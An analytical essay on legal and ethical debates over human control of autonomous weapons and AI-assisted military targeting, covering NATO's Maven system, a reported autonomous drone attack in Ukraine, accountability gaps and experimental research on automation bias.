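Roorda could reply that the law requires only what is feasible, and that checking a type of target sometimes amounts to checking every member of it. If analysts have watched an enemy tank battalion for three days and it is alone in a desert, the only tanks the weapon can find belong to that battalion. Checking each tank again just before the strike would reveal little more about its status, though it might show a crew trying to surrender. This argument is much weaker near a village, where the analysts cannot know what the weapon will find.

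Sari's reading also challenges Roorda's starting point, because if the weapon completes part of the verification by finding the particular object, how well it can do so matters legally. Sari and Ekelhof agree that target selection has many steps and that people carry out most of them, but they disagree about what follows when a machine carries out the last one.

### When the targets are people

In a 2019 briefing, Article 36 argued against using such weapons on people because no sensor can detect that somebody is a lawful target. Sensors detect outlines, movements or gestures, which programmers use as substitutes for legal categories such as membership of an armed group or direct participation in hostilities. Detecting a rifle would not be enough, since civilians may carry rifles and a soldier with one may be surrendering.

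The group draws a comparison with American "signature strikes", in which drone crews attacked groups of men because they showed certain characteristics associated with terrorism, without knowing who they were. People were involved before each strike, but critics still objected that the characteristics matched the legal definitions poorly and put civilian men of military age at particular risk. A weapon that used a similar profile without anyone looking at the sensor data would presumably make the same errors, with one fewer check.

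Article 36 also sees a danger in precautions like Roorda's perimeter. If planners clear an area and then send in a weapon, people who stayed behind or wandered in may have to show that they are not targets, when the attacker should have to show that they are. A farmer who ignored the warning, for example, has no way to explain to a drone why he is there. The law does not allow attackers to shift the burden of proof in this way, because a civilian inside a closed zone keeps full protection.

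The group also argues that killing people by profile is wrong even if the weapon never makes a mistake. A soldier may choose to spare an enemy he could lawfully kill, which a weapon that follows a profile cannot do. This argument is harder to limit to autonomous weapons, because gunners who shell a trench do not consider each soldier in it either.

Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposes banning systems that target people, systems that could change the conditions under which they apply force, and systems whose conditions for applying force nobody can effectively understand. The group accepts that attacks on objects may be justifiable in some limited circumstances. Roorda's list supports the third ban, since an officer who cannot understand what will trigger a weapon does not know how it should work.

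### Targets nobody planned for and attacks nobody can stop

*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), by the Italian academics Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, directly criticised the Dutch approach and cited Roorda and Ekelhof as others who take it. Amoroso and Tamburrini belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for a ban. They accept that planning can supply some of the necessary control in deliberate targeting, but consider it largely unhelpful in dynamic targeting because the planners have little to plan with.

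Roorda partly concedes this, since one of his ways to reduce uncertainty is to limit operations that lead to dynamic targeting. The objection also applies less to a weapon sent after a known radar that has moved than to one that searches for any target it can find. But armed forces are likely to want a searching weapon most when they have not found the target, which is when their earlier decisions provide the least information.

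Amoroso and Tamburrini are more troubled by the period after launch, when the state still owes civilians a duty of care but nobody acting for it can influence events. They think the problem is worst when the weapon loiters, because the conditions that justified the launch can change while it circles.

The Dutch council answered that people have used weapons without perfect knowledge of the target area since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons have made it possible to abort an attack in flight. If the law required attackers to be able to stop every attack after launch, it would prohibit ordinary artillery.

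That reply is correct about the law but less convincing about time. A shell might be in the air for 40 seconds, while a loitering weapon might search for three hours. Far more can change in that time, and the commander knew this when choosing the weapon. If a version with a working recall link was available, the duty to choose means of attack that minimise civilian harm may well have required the commander to use it.

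Amoroso and Tamburrini propose different levels of control for different uses, adapted from a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
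5. A program selects and attacks targets on the basis of goals that people set beforehand.

They would require one of the top two levels by default. States could agree on exceptions, such as level 3 for planned targets and level 4 for guns that defend ships or bases. They reject level 5 altogether, and Roorda's tank-hunting platform is a level 5 system.

The two sides are closer on planned targets than this suggests. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that people made the targeting decision during planning, so the operator at level 3 only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. The two sides still disagree about whether somebody has to check again just before the attack. Supporters of autonomous weapons can object that requiring this check would let an enemy stop the attack by jamming the weapon's link, since a weapon that receives no approval would have to break off. This is a real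 military disadvantage, and it is greatest against enemies with good jammers, against whom forces most want to use these weapons.

The Red Cross has sided with the critics, objecting in 2019 that the idea of control in the wider loop does "not adequately capture the requirement for human control" under the law (quoted in Amoroso and Tamburrini).

### Who answers for a mistake

If many people share control, they may also share the blame so widely that nobody bears it. Amoroso and Tamburrini list the commander, the staff overseeing the operation, the manufacturer, the engineers, the programmers and those who reviewed the weapon. Each could plead a limited role, or claim that nobody could have predicted what such a complicated system would do. If prosecutors could not prove intent, knowledge or recklessness, a court would have to acquit them all, even if the same act by a soldier would have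 been a war crime.

The Dutch council called this a shift in accountability, not a gap. Investigators could always trace the attack back to the decision to deploy, and a commander who used the weapon recklessly could be criminally liable. As examples of evidence for recklessness, the council gave using the weapon in a kind of situation for which it was not developed and leaving it to badly trained operators. On this view, the weapon's complexity does not excuse a commander, because complexity and a long delay before the strike are reasons for more restraint.

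However, the council acknowledged that most scholars read the statute of the International Criminal Court as excluding recklessness, so some of these cases could not succeed there. It relied instead on national courts, which all recognize some form of recklessness, but this helps only if the commander's own country is willing to prosecute.

Roorda answers that impunity in war is not unique to autonomous weapons and that states should deal with it in their criminal law. The embassy bombing in Belgrade and the hospital attack in Kunduz support him, since crewed aircraft carried out both and investigators found that a long chain of people had contributed to each mistake. But an autonomous weapon would lengthen that chain and remove the crew, who were among the most useful witnesses at Kunduz. The council recommended that autonomous weapons record their data and send it to a database, which would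 help investigators if the data link worked.

A recent case shows both problems. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), León Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026. Drawing on press reports, he writes that operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and that it flew without a link to any person, failed to clear a building and exploded near people taking shelter. He asks who intended those deaths, since the operators chose a category of target and not a victim.

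The question is fair, but this may not be the hardest case for existing law. Propane tanks at a petrol station are normally civilian objects. Unless the tanks served the Ukrainian forces, the people who chose them had already chosen an unlawful target, and a prosecutor could charge them for it. Blame would be harder to assign if the operators had chosen a lawful type of target, taken reasonable precautions and still killed three people. In that case they, like a careful bomber crew, might have committed no crime under existing law.

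### A worked illustration

The Dutch council, following Article 36, noted that the risk to civilians rises when a weapon operates for longer, covers a wider area, uses broader target criteria, or meets more people and objects that could match those criteria. A simple formula can show how these interact:

**expected wrong engagements = civilian lookalikes met × chance of misclassifying each**

To take an example with invented figures, suppose a weapon searches 10 square kilometres for 30 minutes, looking for one model of tank. The area contains 0.5 lookalikes per square kilometre, or 5 in total. These are civilian objects that the sensor could confuse with the target, mostly tractors and excavators. Another 6 per hour drive into the area, so 3 arrive during the search. If the weapon encounters all 8 and misclassifies each with a probability of 2 percent, the expected number of wrong engagements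 is 8 × 0.02 = 0.16 per launch, or about one for every six launches.

The larger area below has a boundary twice as long, so twice as many vehicles arrive per hour. The broader target type, "any large military vehicle", has four times as many lookalikes, each with a 5 percent chance of error.

| Plan | Area | Search time | Lookalikes met | Chance of error | Expected wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
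| Original | 10 km² | 30 minutes | 8 | 2% | 0.16 |
| Larger area | 40 km² | 30 minutes | 26 | 2% | 0.52 |
| Longer search | 10 km² | 3 hours | 23 | 2% | 0.46 |
| Broader target type | 10 km² | 30 minutes | 32 | 5% | 1.6 |
| All three changes | 40 km² | 3 hours | 224 | 5% | 11.2 |

Broadening the target type increases the result the most, because it raises both numbers in the formula. Together, the three changes make the result 70 times as large, even though the weapon's hardware stays the same. This supports Roorda's claim that people can control the effects through planning, but also shows how much harm bad planning can do.

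The formula leaves out several things. A weapon with one warhead cannot attack 11 tractors, so for that weapon the last row means only that it will almost certainly attack a tractor unless it finds a tank very early. The 2 percent error rate probably comes from tests and may not hold in fog or against decoys. If the weapon circles back over the same tractor ten times, it may get ten chances to misclassify it. Errors may also come in clusters, since software that mistakes one tractor for a tank is likely to make the same mistake with others of that model.

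The formula also counts every mistake equally. In Article 36's example, a weapon that recognises vehicles by shape and heat might attack a school bus, which is far worse than hitting an empty excavator. The formula leaves out civilians standing near a real tank, soldiers who have surrendered, and the military advantage of the attack. The law sets no acceptable error rate, so even 0.01 does not make an attack lawful. A commander should also compare the figure with the alternatives, because pilots misidentify vehicles too, as they did with the refugees' tractors near Djakovica.

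### An anti-radar loitering munition

Suppose staff in the invented relief operation want to launch a weapon like the Harpy at a mobile radar under the air corridor. They have mapped the military radars there, they know which signal the weapon will home in on, and no civilian radar within its search area transmits anything similar, so the number of lookalikes is close to zero. If the search is short and the intelligence recent, the officer can answer all of Roorda's questions reasonably well.

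Even a seeker that identified every radar correctly could not tell whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians. If the crew parked the radar beside a school, its signal would be the same as in an empty field. The weapon would then hit a lawful target but might cause excessive civilian harm. Staff would have to prevent this by keeping schools, houses and busy roads out of the search area, because nobody could judge the surroundings after launch.

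With those limits, Roorda's argument works well for this weapon, but it is weak if an officer launches over a wide area on a guess, because the officer would not know how many civilian radars were there or what was next to the military ones. By Roorda's test, the officer should postpone that launch.

### A tank-hunting weapon near a village

Suppose enemy tanks have been seen near a farming village, and staff propose the original plan from the table. An expected 0.16 wrong engagements per launch is a lot when each one may kill a farmer. Villagers may also flee in convoys during the search, which would change the number of lookalikes within minutes.

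The planners could exclude the village, its fields and its roads, and have the weapon search only 4 square kilometres of forest for 15 minutes. If the forest holds 0.1 lookalikes per square kilometre and one more enters per hour, the weapon would encounter an average of 0.65 lookalikes per launch. If it wrongly attacks 2 percent of them, the expected number of wrong engagements is 0.013 per launch, or about one in every 77 launches. The planners would still have to ask about loggers and about families hiding from the fighting, who would not appear in a count of vehicles.

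Tighter limits would not help much inside the village. If a tank is standing in a farmyard with people in the cellar, whether an attack would be excessive depends on the particular house and on what the tank is doing. An officer with a live picture could wait for the tank to drive off, but one who launched the weapon an hour ago could only have guessed at this situation. Approving "tanks in the village" as targets before launch would mean accepting the civilian harm from an attack anywhere a tank might stop.

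Roorda and his critics would probably agree about the village and an empty desert. They would disagree about the forest, because the limits there make a mistake unlikely but nobody looks at the tank before the weapon attacks it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would want a person to approve the attack even there. Roorda would allow it if the officer is convinced that the effects will be lawful, but he does not say how sure the officer must be. The officer who wants the tanks destroyed therefore also decides whether the uncertainty is acceptable.

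### The attack near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist was the first to report a much less restricted launch, in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), he said that ten quadcopters had gone to the front about two years earlier in a "Terminator mode", with no video and no connection to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said.

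The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes before searching, the Ukrainian site Главком reported in *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. People later checked the area with piloted drones and concluded that the quadcopters had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Kokhanovskyy described the attack as a test that nobody had repeated on a larger scale.

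Most of this is unverified. *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, an article on another Ukrainian site, Головне в Україні, reported that a Ukrainian unit had run the test and that Kokhanovskyy was not present. There is no video of the attack. The piloted drones could show dead soldiers and a wrecked truck, but other weapons might have hit both, since the front line was under constant fire. No public account names the unit or the dead. The date is also uncertain, because Kokhanovskyy said the test took place during Ukrainian counteroffensive action, and Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, not 2024.

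ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) attributed the claim to a weapons manufacturer, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still wrote "if confirmed" in August, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz presents the deaths as fact in his argument for a treaty. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in making his industry's drones sound effective, although he was admitting to something Ukraine's defence ministry bans, full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Officials at the same event said they were discussing with companies whether to relax the rules.

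If the account is accurate, people decided before the launch which strip of the front line to send the drones to, how many to send and when. The short flight left little time for the situation to change. What they knew about the area is not public. They may have watched it for days and found only Russian soldiers there, or they may have assumed that no one else was there.

The choice of target is the bigger problem. A mode that attacks everything it finds barely restricts the type of target, and that restriction mattered most in the worked illustration. Reliable intelligence that no civilians were present could have removed much of the risk to them, but it could not have protected a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender, because nobody was watching and the drones reportedly attacked whatever they found. Gunners shelling the same trench might also have missed a surrender, but with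 a spotter drone overhead they could have stopped firing once they saw it.

Roorda's argument would therefore justify this launch only if the people responsible had good reason to believe that everyone the drones could find would still be a lawful target when the drones arrived, which is a lot to know about a battlefield. Without video, the unit also had to work out afterwards what its drones had done. If one of the ten had killed a civilian and another weapon had then hit the same place, the unit might never have learned of the death.

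## How people judge targets proposed by software

The drones near Bakhmut reportedly attacked with nobody watching. In a headquarters, a person may look at the screen and approve the strike, but software has determined what is on the screen. Ekelhof argued in 2018 that the debate should therefore move from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting, meaning the use of increasingly autonomous software anywhere in the targeting process. She thinks a program that labels a man on a roof as a combatant can influence who is attacked as much as a weapon does, and possibly more, even though the program doesn't fire anything.

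### How earlier decisions can become thin

Suppose the staff of the invented relief operation use software to search satellite images for mobile radars. It flags 300 objects and ranks them. An analyst opens the top 40 and spends two minutes on each. The validation board reviews folders containing the software's pictures and labels, and the commander approves a list. People decided at every step, but if the software labelled a grain dryer as a radar, they may all have repeated the error. Nobody has looked at the other 260 objects, one of which may be the radar that guards the air corridor.

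Before the Belgrade embassy bombing, reviewers accepted the same wrong location without any software proposing targets. Such software could make this kind of shared error much more common. That would weaken Roorda's argument that decisions before launch can be enough, because the argument depends on those decisions being well informed.

Armed forces want the software because they collect far more material than people can examine. According to Ekelhof, one person would have needed 24 years to watch the footage American drones recorded in 2008. Nearly a decade later, a single video feed still occupied at least three technicians, and analysts could process only 10 to 15 percent of the material. They spent about 80 percent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets.

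She therefore thinks that software could also increase human control, by showing a commander more of what is happening around a target or revealing connections within an enemy's air defences that analysts had missed. Whether it does depends largely on how a headquarters uses the time it saves. An analyst who no longer has to count trucks could spend that time finding out who lives next to the radar. If her superiors give her thirty more targets instead, she may know less about each one than before.

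*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, complains that the organisational, procedural and human side of modern targeting receives less attention than the technology.

### What NATO uses

NATO's main software for proposing targets comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring artificial intelligence to its forces. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the American data company Palantir became the main contractor. NATO completed its purchase of a version called Maven Smart System NATO on 25 March 2025, only six months after setting out what it needed. NATO's communications agency, NCIA, says in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) that the system supports intelligence fusion, targeting, battlefield awareness, planning and faster decisions.

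NATO staff first used the Maven Smart System in an exercise in May 2025. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, said a larger exercise later that year, Steadfast Duel, was to be the system's "first real test". The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. It also received security accreditation for NATO's classified network, so staff can use it on missions as well as exercises, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), from SHAPE, the Supreme Commander's headquarters. It now has more than 10,000 users, according to the director of NATO's Maven task force, quoted in SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

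None of these announcements specifies which phases of the targeting cycle use Maven or who approves its output. NATO's targeting doctrine still makes people responsible for every approval, so the safest assumption is that the usual officers decide. Lieutenant Colonel Amanda Gustave's slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (2026), give some idea of where the software fits. Gustave, the chief data officer at the Supreme Commander's headquarters, describes language software that extracts people, places and relationships from intelligence reports to build a picture of the enemy's forces. She also lists faster allocation of weapons to targets among the improvements AI could bring. The table matches these functions with the doctrine's phases, but NATO has not published such a list.

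| Software function | Phase it would probably serve | Who approves under NATO doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Building a picture of enemy forces from reports | 2, target development | Chair of the Target Validation Board |
| Matching weapons to targets | 3 and 4, capabilities analysis and commander's decision | Joint task force commander |
| Showing current positions and sensor data | 5, execution | Holder of target engagement authority |

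Colonel Arnel David, the task force's director, describes AI as a "digital staff officer" that offers commanders several options but does not decide. In Defence iQ's *Warfighting at Machine Speed*, he says a human remains in the loop for lethal engagements. He also calls the options "pre-vetted", without explaining who vets them or how. A commander who chooses between three plans for attacking a command post has made a real choice, but the software may have discarded a better plan.

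His colleague Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, instead stressed to SIGNAL Media that machines must exchange data directly and that a human "can only get involved when they have to". He was discussing how land forces could coordinate in future autonomous warfare, not describing an approval rule. There is pressure for speed elsewhere in NATO too. A general at NATO Allied Land Command (2025) praised AI for "turning live data into rapid lethal decisions".

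Lubecke also gave an example of software that strengthens control. If a country provides an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, staff can attach a tag that keeps the image out of targeting work, whereas previously they had to remember the condition.

NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops future capabilities, is working on a separate project, Next Generation Targeting, that would go further than NATO's present software. It is meant to cut 10,000 potential targets to a prioritised list of 1,000 and to more than halve the time from information to decision. Staff would enter the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and "legal thresholds" into an automated targeting system, and smaller staffs would validate more targets. The command planned to test the project at three events between June and October 2026.

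The command promises that human judgment will remain "the ultimate authority". Commanders would exercise that authority mainly over the 1,000 targets on the list, since they would hardly have time to examine the 9,000 the software left out. It is also unclear what a legal threshold for proportionality would be, and a casualty limit alone cannot settle whether an attack is proportionate.

### The American doctrine of April 2026

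The revised American targeting doctrine, which includes a new chapter on the future of targeting, anticipates that AI will initiate actions while people monitor it. According to Bloomberg News, which reviewed the text, the doctrine also states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require American forces to "adopt completely autonomous systems".

The same doctrine tells forces not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix warns that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tools they use. The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but does not supply them.

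The Pentagon, which maintains that a human stays in the loop, also told Bloomberg that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is easier to accept for "strike" than for "select", because the person who makes the final selection chooses from candidates that the software has found. In the American version of Maven, computer vision draws a yellow box around a possible target in a satellite image or drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the user can then pick that target, see a ranked list of aircraft or weapons that could attack it, and order the strike from the same screen.

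American doctrine doesn't bind NATO, which would need its members' agreement to adopt anything similar. But NATO borrows a lot from the United States, including its method for estimating collateral damage and now Maven. Allied officers also train with American units that work this way. NATO members took part in an American exercise with Maven in 2023, and in 2026 the US Army's V Corps and allied partners practised "AI-enabled targeting" in an exercise connected with NATO's eastern flank, according to DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, a US military news release. If American forces came to treat monitoring as sufficient, an allied commander might receive targets that no American had examined in the way the commander's own staff would have.

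### Seconds per decision

The best published figures on the workload come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco and her colleagues interviewed members of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and the companies that developed Maven with it, and watched one development exercise. She reports that in exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an American cell in the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target.

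That number was a goal, and Probasco does not report that the corps reached it. To make 1,000 decisions an hour, 20 people could spend an average of only 72 seconds of one person's time on each.

| How the cell divides the work | Time per decision |
|---|---|
| One commander approves everything | 3.6 seconds |
| Five officers share the decisions | 18 seconds |
| All 20 share them, each deciding alone | 72 seconds |
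| All 20 share them, with an analyst, an operations officer and a lawyer on each | 24 seconds per person |

These figures do not allow for breaks or interruptions. The cell could gain time by dismissing obvious mistakes quickly. If it dismissed half the targets in five seconds each, it would have about 139 seconds for each of the other 500. That may be enough time to confirm that an object in an open field is a tank, but it is not enough to establish whether a building is still a hospital.

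If a proper check took three people ten minutes, or 30 minutes of staff time, a cell of 20 could complete 40 checks an hour. Completing 1,000 an hour would require 500 people. An army that wants that speed with a small staff therefore has to shorten the checks or do most of them beforehand.

According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average does not measure how long people spent considering each target, because several headquarters could work at the same time and staff had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. CSIS considers that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but CSIS offers much better evidence of the speed than of the rigour.

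The journalist Katrina Manson, who has written a book on Project Maven, is less confident. GZERO Media (2026) reports her finding that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, which analyse and generate text, and 5,000 afterwards. She says that people's ability to verify or cross-check has quietly weakened as the process has sped up.

The need for checks depends on how often the software is wrong. Tech Brew cites American military tests from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against about 84 percent for human analysts. At that rate, about 400 of every 1,000 labels from the software would be wrong. If reviewers caught 84 percent of the wrong labels, a figure assumed here from the analysts' score, they would miss 64. If haste reduced that to 50 percent, they would miss 200. The software has changed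 since 2024, and a wrong label does not always lead to an attack, since mistaking a truck for a tree removes a potential target. NATO has not published comparable results for its own version.

### Trusting software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which an analyst acts on wrong advice, such as by putting a grain dryer on the target list because the software labeled it a radar. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which she misses a real radar because the software did not flag it. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the screen prompts her to check again.

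People can also distrust good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had done better. An officer who has watched the software confuse tractors with tanks might ignore its correct warning that a column of vehicles is carrying refugees. Telling staff to be more suspicious of software would lead them to accept fewer of its errors, but could easily lead them to reject more of its good advice.

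Workload and tiredness probably make both problems worse, because a person with no time to check an answer can only accept or reject it on instinct. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, point out that drone crews, though far from the battlefield, suffer fatigue and cognitive overload, which slow their reactions and lead to wrong decisions. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals, as radar operators do, began to miss more of them within half an hour. Reviewing software that is usually right is similar, because the reviewer is watching for rare mistakes.

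People who rely on software may also lose the skill they need to catch its mistakes. There is little public evidence of this from targeting, but a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI in some colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before AI was introduced, but in 22.4 percent of those done without AI afterwards. They were not randomly assigned to use AI, and other changes may explain part of the drop. Analysts who stop searching images themselves might lose their skill in the same way, and a headquarters would only find out when the software failed.

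### What the experiments found

The largest relevant experiment is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. Participants first answered alone and could then change their answer after advice from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers varied how well tested or trained the adviser was said to be, and a control group got no advice.

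People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could do harm if it gives officers confidence in the software without showing them how it fails. But the participants were members of the public who worked alone and whose mistakes had no consequences. New users in a headquarters may well over-rely on the software too, but probably not to the same degree.

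Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) simulated a decision closer to a lethal one in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. More than 500 people viewed images in a simulated drone mission, decided whether each showed an enemy or civilians, and chose whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision 58 percent of the time in one experiment and 67 percent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. The images were deliberately hard to remember, so participants had little memory to check the robot's answer against. A NATO analyst can normally look at the image again, but might not do so if 200 others are waiting.

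Experts do better than the public, but wrong suggestions still mislead them. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced classified about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 45 percent. The study may be the best guide to how image analysts would behave, because the participants were professionals doing familiar work. Unlike analysts in wartime, though, they had no enemy trying to deceive them or commander waiting for an answer.

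A 2025 study of 28 pathology experts by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure*, found a smaller effect. The experts abandoned a correct assessment for wrong AI advice in 7 percent of cases, but their overall performance improved with the AI. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make their consequences worse. This is evidence that haste does not always increase automation bias. At 1,000 decisions an hour, however, a 7 percent rate would mean 70 such reversals an hour.

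*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that research with military participants remains scarce, and describes an experiment that compares cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups identify a target with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. Because the groups are otherwise similar, a difference between them would suggest that military training, or the kind of person who chooses it, matters. Cadets are a better model for junior officers than the general public is, but they have not worked a night shift with a lawyer and a general on a target that is about to move. So although the experiments establish fairly well that people can defer to bad advice, NATO cannot infer from them how often a trained staff would do so.

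### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Crews of the American Patriot air-defence system had to judge a computer's classifications in combat during the invasion of Iraq. On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery began to track a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. The computer classified the Tornado's flight profile as that of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's own.

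According to the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the crew queried the aircraft with the electronic identification system and received no answer. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Believing they were defending themselves, they fired and killed both men on board, Kevin Main and David Williams.

The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to relay messages through another battery and could not see the wider airspace picture. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The board also found the criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than just the threat from Iraq. The crew's training had focused on recognising generic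 threats rather than spotting false alarms.

The crew checked the computer's classification, but silence could come from either a missile or a friendly aircraft with broken equipment. They had a minute to decide and their own lives seemed to be at risk, so they took the silence as confirmation of the classification. Automation bias may have contributed, but people more suspicious of the computer might also have fired if they had the same information and the same amount of time.

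On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. American investigators concluded that the system had misidentified his aircraft as an Iraqi missile. Official public summaries give less detail about what this crew could check and how long they had. Ekelhof lists the American investigations and a 2004 study by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses among the sources that are still relevant to software in targeting.

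The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. The system had successfully engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, counting one probable success. But it operated largely automatically, and crews learned to trust its software. The board thought this suited a heavy missile attack, which never came, and recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It also found that the electronic identification system had performed very poorly and that batteries were badly connected to other sensors.

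Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Suppose the software recognised every enemy missile and mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about 4 false alarms and 9 true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be about friendly aircraft. A crew told that the software was 99.99 percent accurate on friendly aircraft would probably not expect this.

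John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns, warned in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about as long to decide as the 18th Airborne Corps's cell would have per target at 1,000 decisions an hour. But Patriot crews had reason to hurry, because a missile heading for a radar will arrive within seconds or minutes. A headquarters often has no such reason, since a bridge on a target list will usually still be there the next day.

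### What could make human review better

Training helps with some errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, a 2000 study using simulated flight tasks, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that teaching participants about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Such teaching might therefore stop an analyst from accepting the grain dryer as a target, but it would not help her find the radar the software didn't flag. Practice with software that fails seems more promising. In a 2008 study, J. Elin Bahner and colleagues found that engineering students who had experienced such failures in training checked a diagnostic aid more carefully, though some still followed wrong advice.

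More than 100 people attended NATO's Maven training in August 2025, according to NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. The training had one version for general users and another for developers. The Centre has not said whether either version included wrong output for participants to detect. Given the experience of the Patriot crews, the training should include it.

Adding another reviewer may help less than commanders expect. Skitka's two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone. Both crew members saw the same displays, just as members of a validation board may all read the same target folder. A second reviewer is more useful with separate information, such as a recent photograph from the ground or a list of diplomatic buildings. Colonel David says in Defence iQ that NATO's system records where each piece of data came from and how software has processed it. Staff could use this record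 to discover, for example, that three reports confirming a radar all come from one satellite image, but they would have to read and understand it first, which is hard to do in 24 seconds.

Software can also provide the independent check. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg News that an automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. This could help catch mistakes like the missed no-strike entry at Kunduz. But if staff come to rely on the comparison, a clinic missing from the maps could look safer to attack than before.

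Another approach is to have people form their own view before they see the software's answer. In a 2024 experiment by Ujué Agudo and colleagues, participants judged whether defendants were guilty with help from a system that was sometimes wrong. They were more accurate when they made their own judgment before seeing the system's. The result supports having analysts describe an image before the software marks a possible target in it. Doing this for every image would lose most of the time the software saves, so a headquarters might do it only for targets near civilians, or for a random sample, which would also show how often analysts and software disagree.

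Showing people how uncertain the software is can also help, if the numbers are right. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) tested 30 instructor pilots in a simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. In war, though, an enemy will try to make the software give wrong answers with high confidence scores. A good decoy might score 95 percent because it looks like a radar, and the score would then wrongly reassure the analyst.

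Slower approval has some experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, ask for it or decide for themselves first. Taken together, these measures reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but they did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so users under pressure might ask developers to remove the features that protect them from error.

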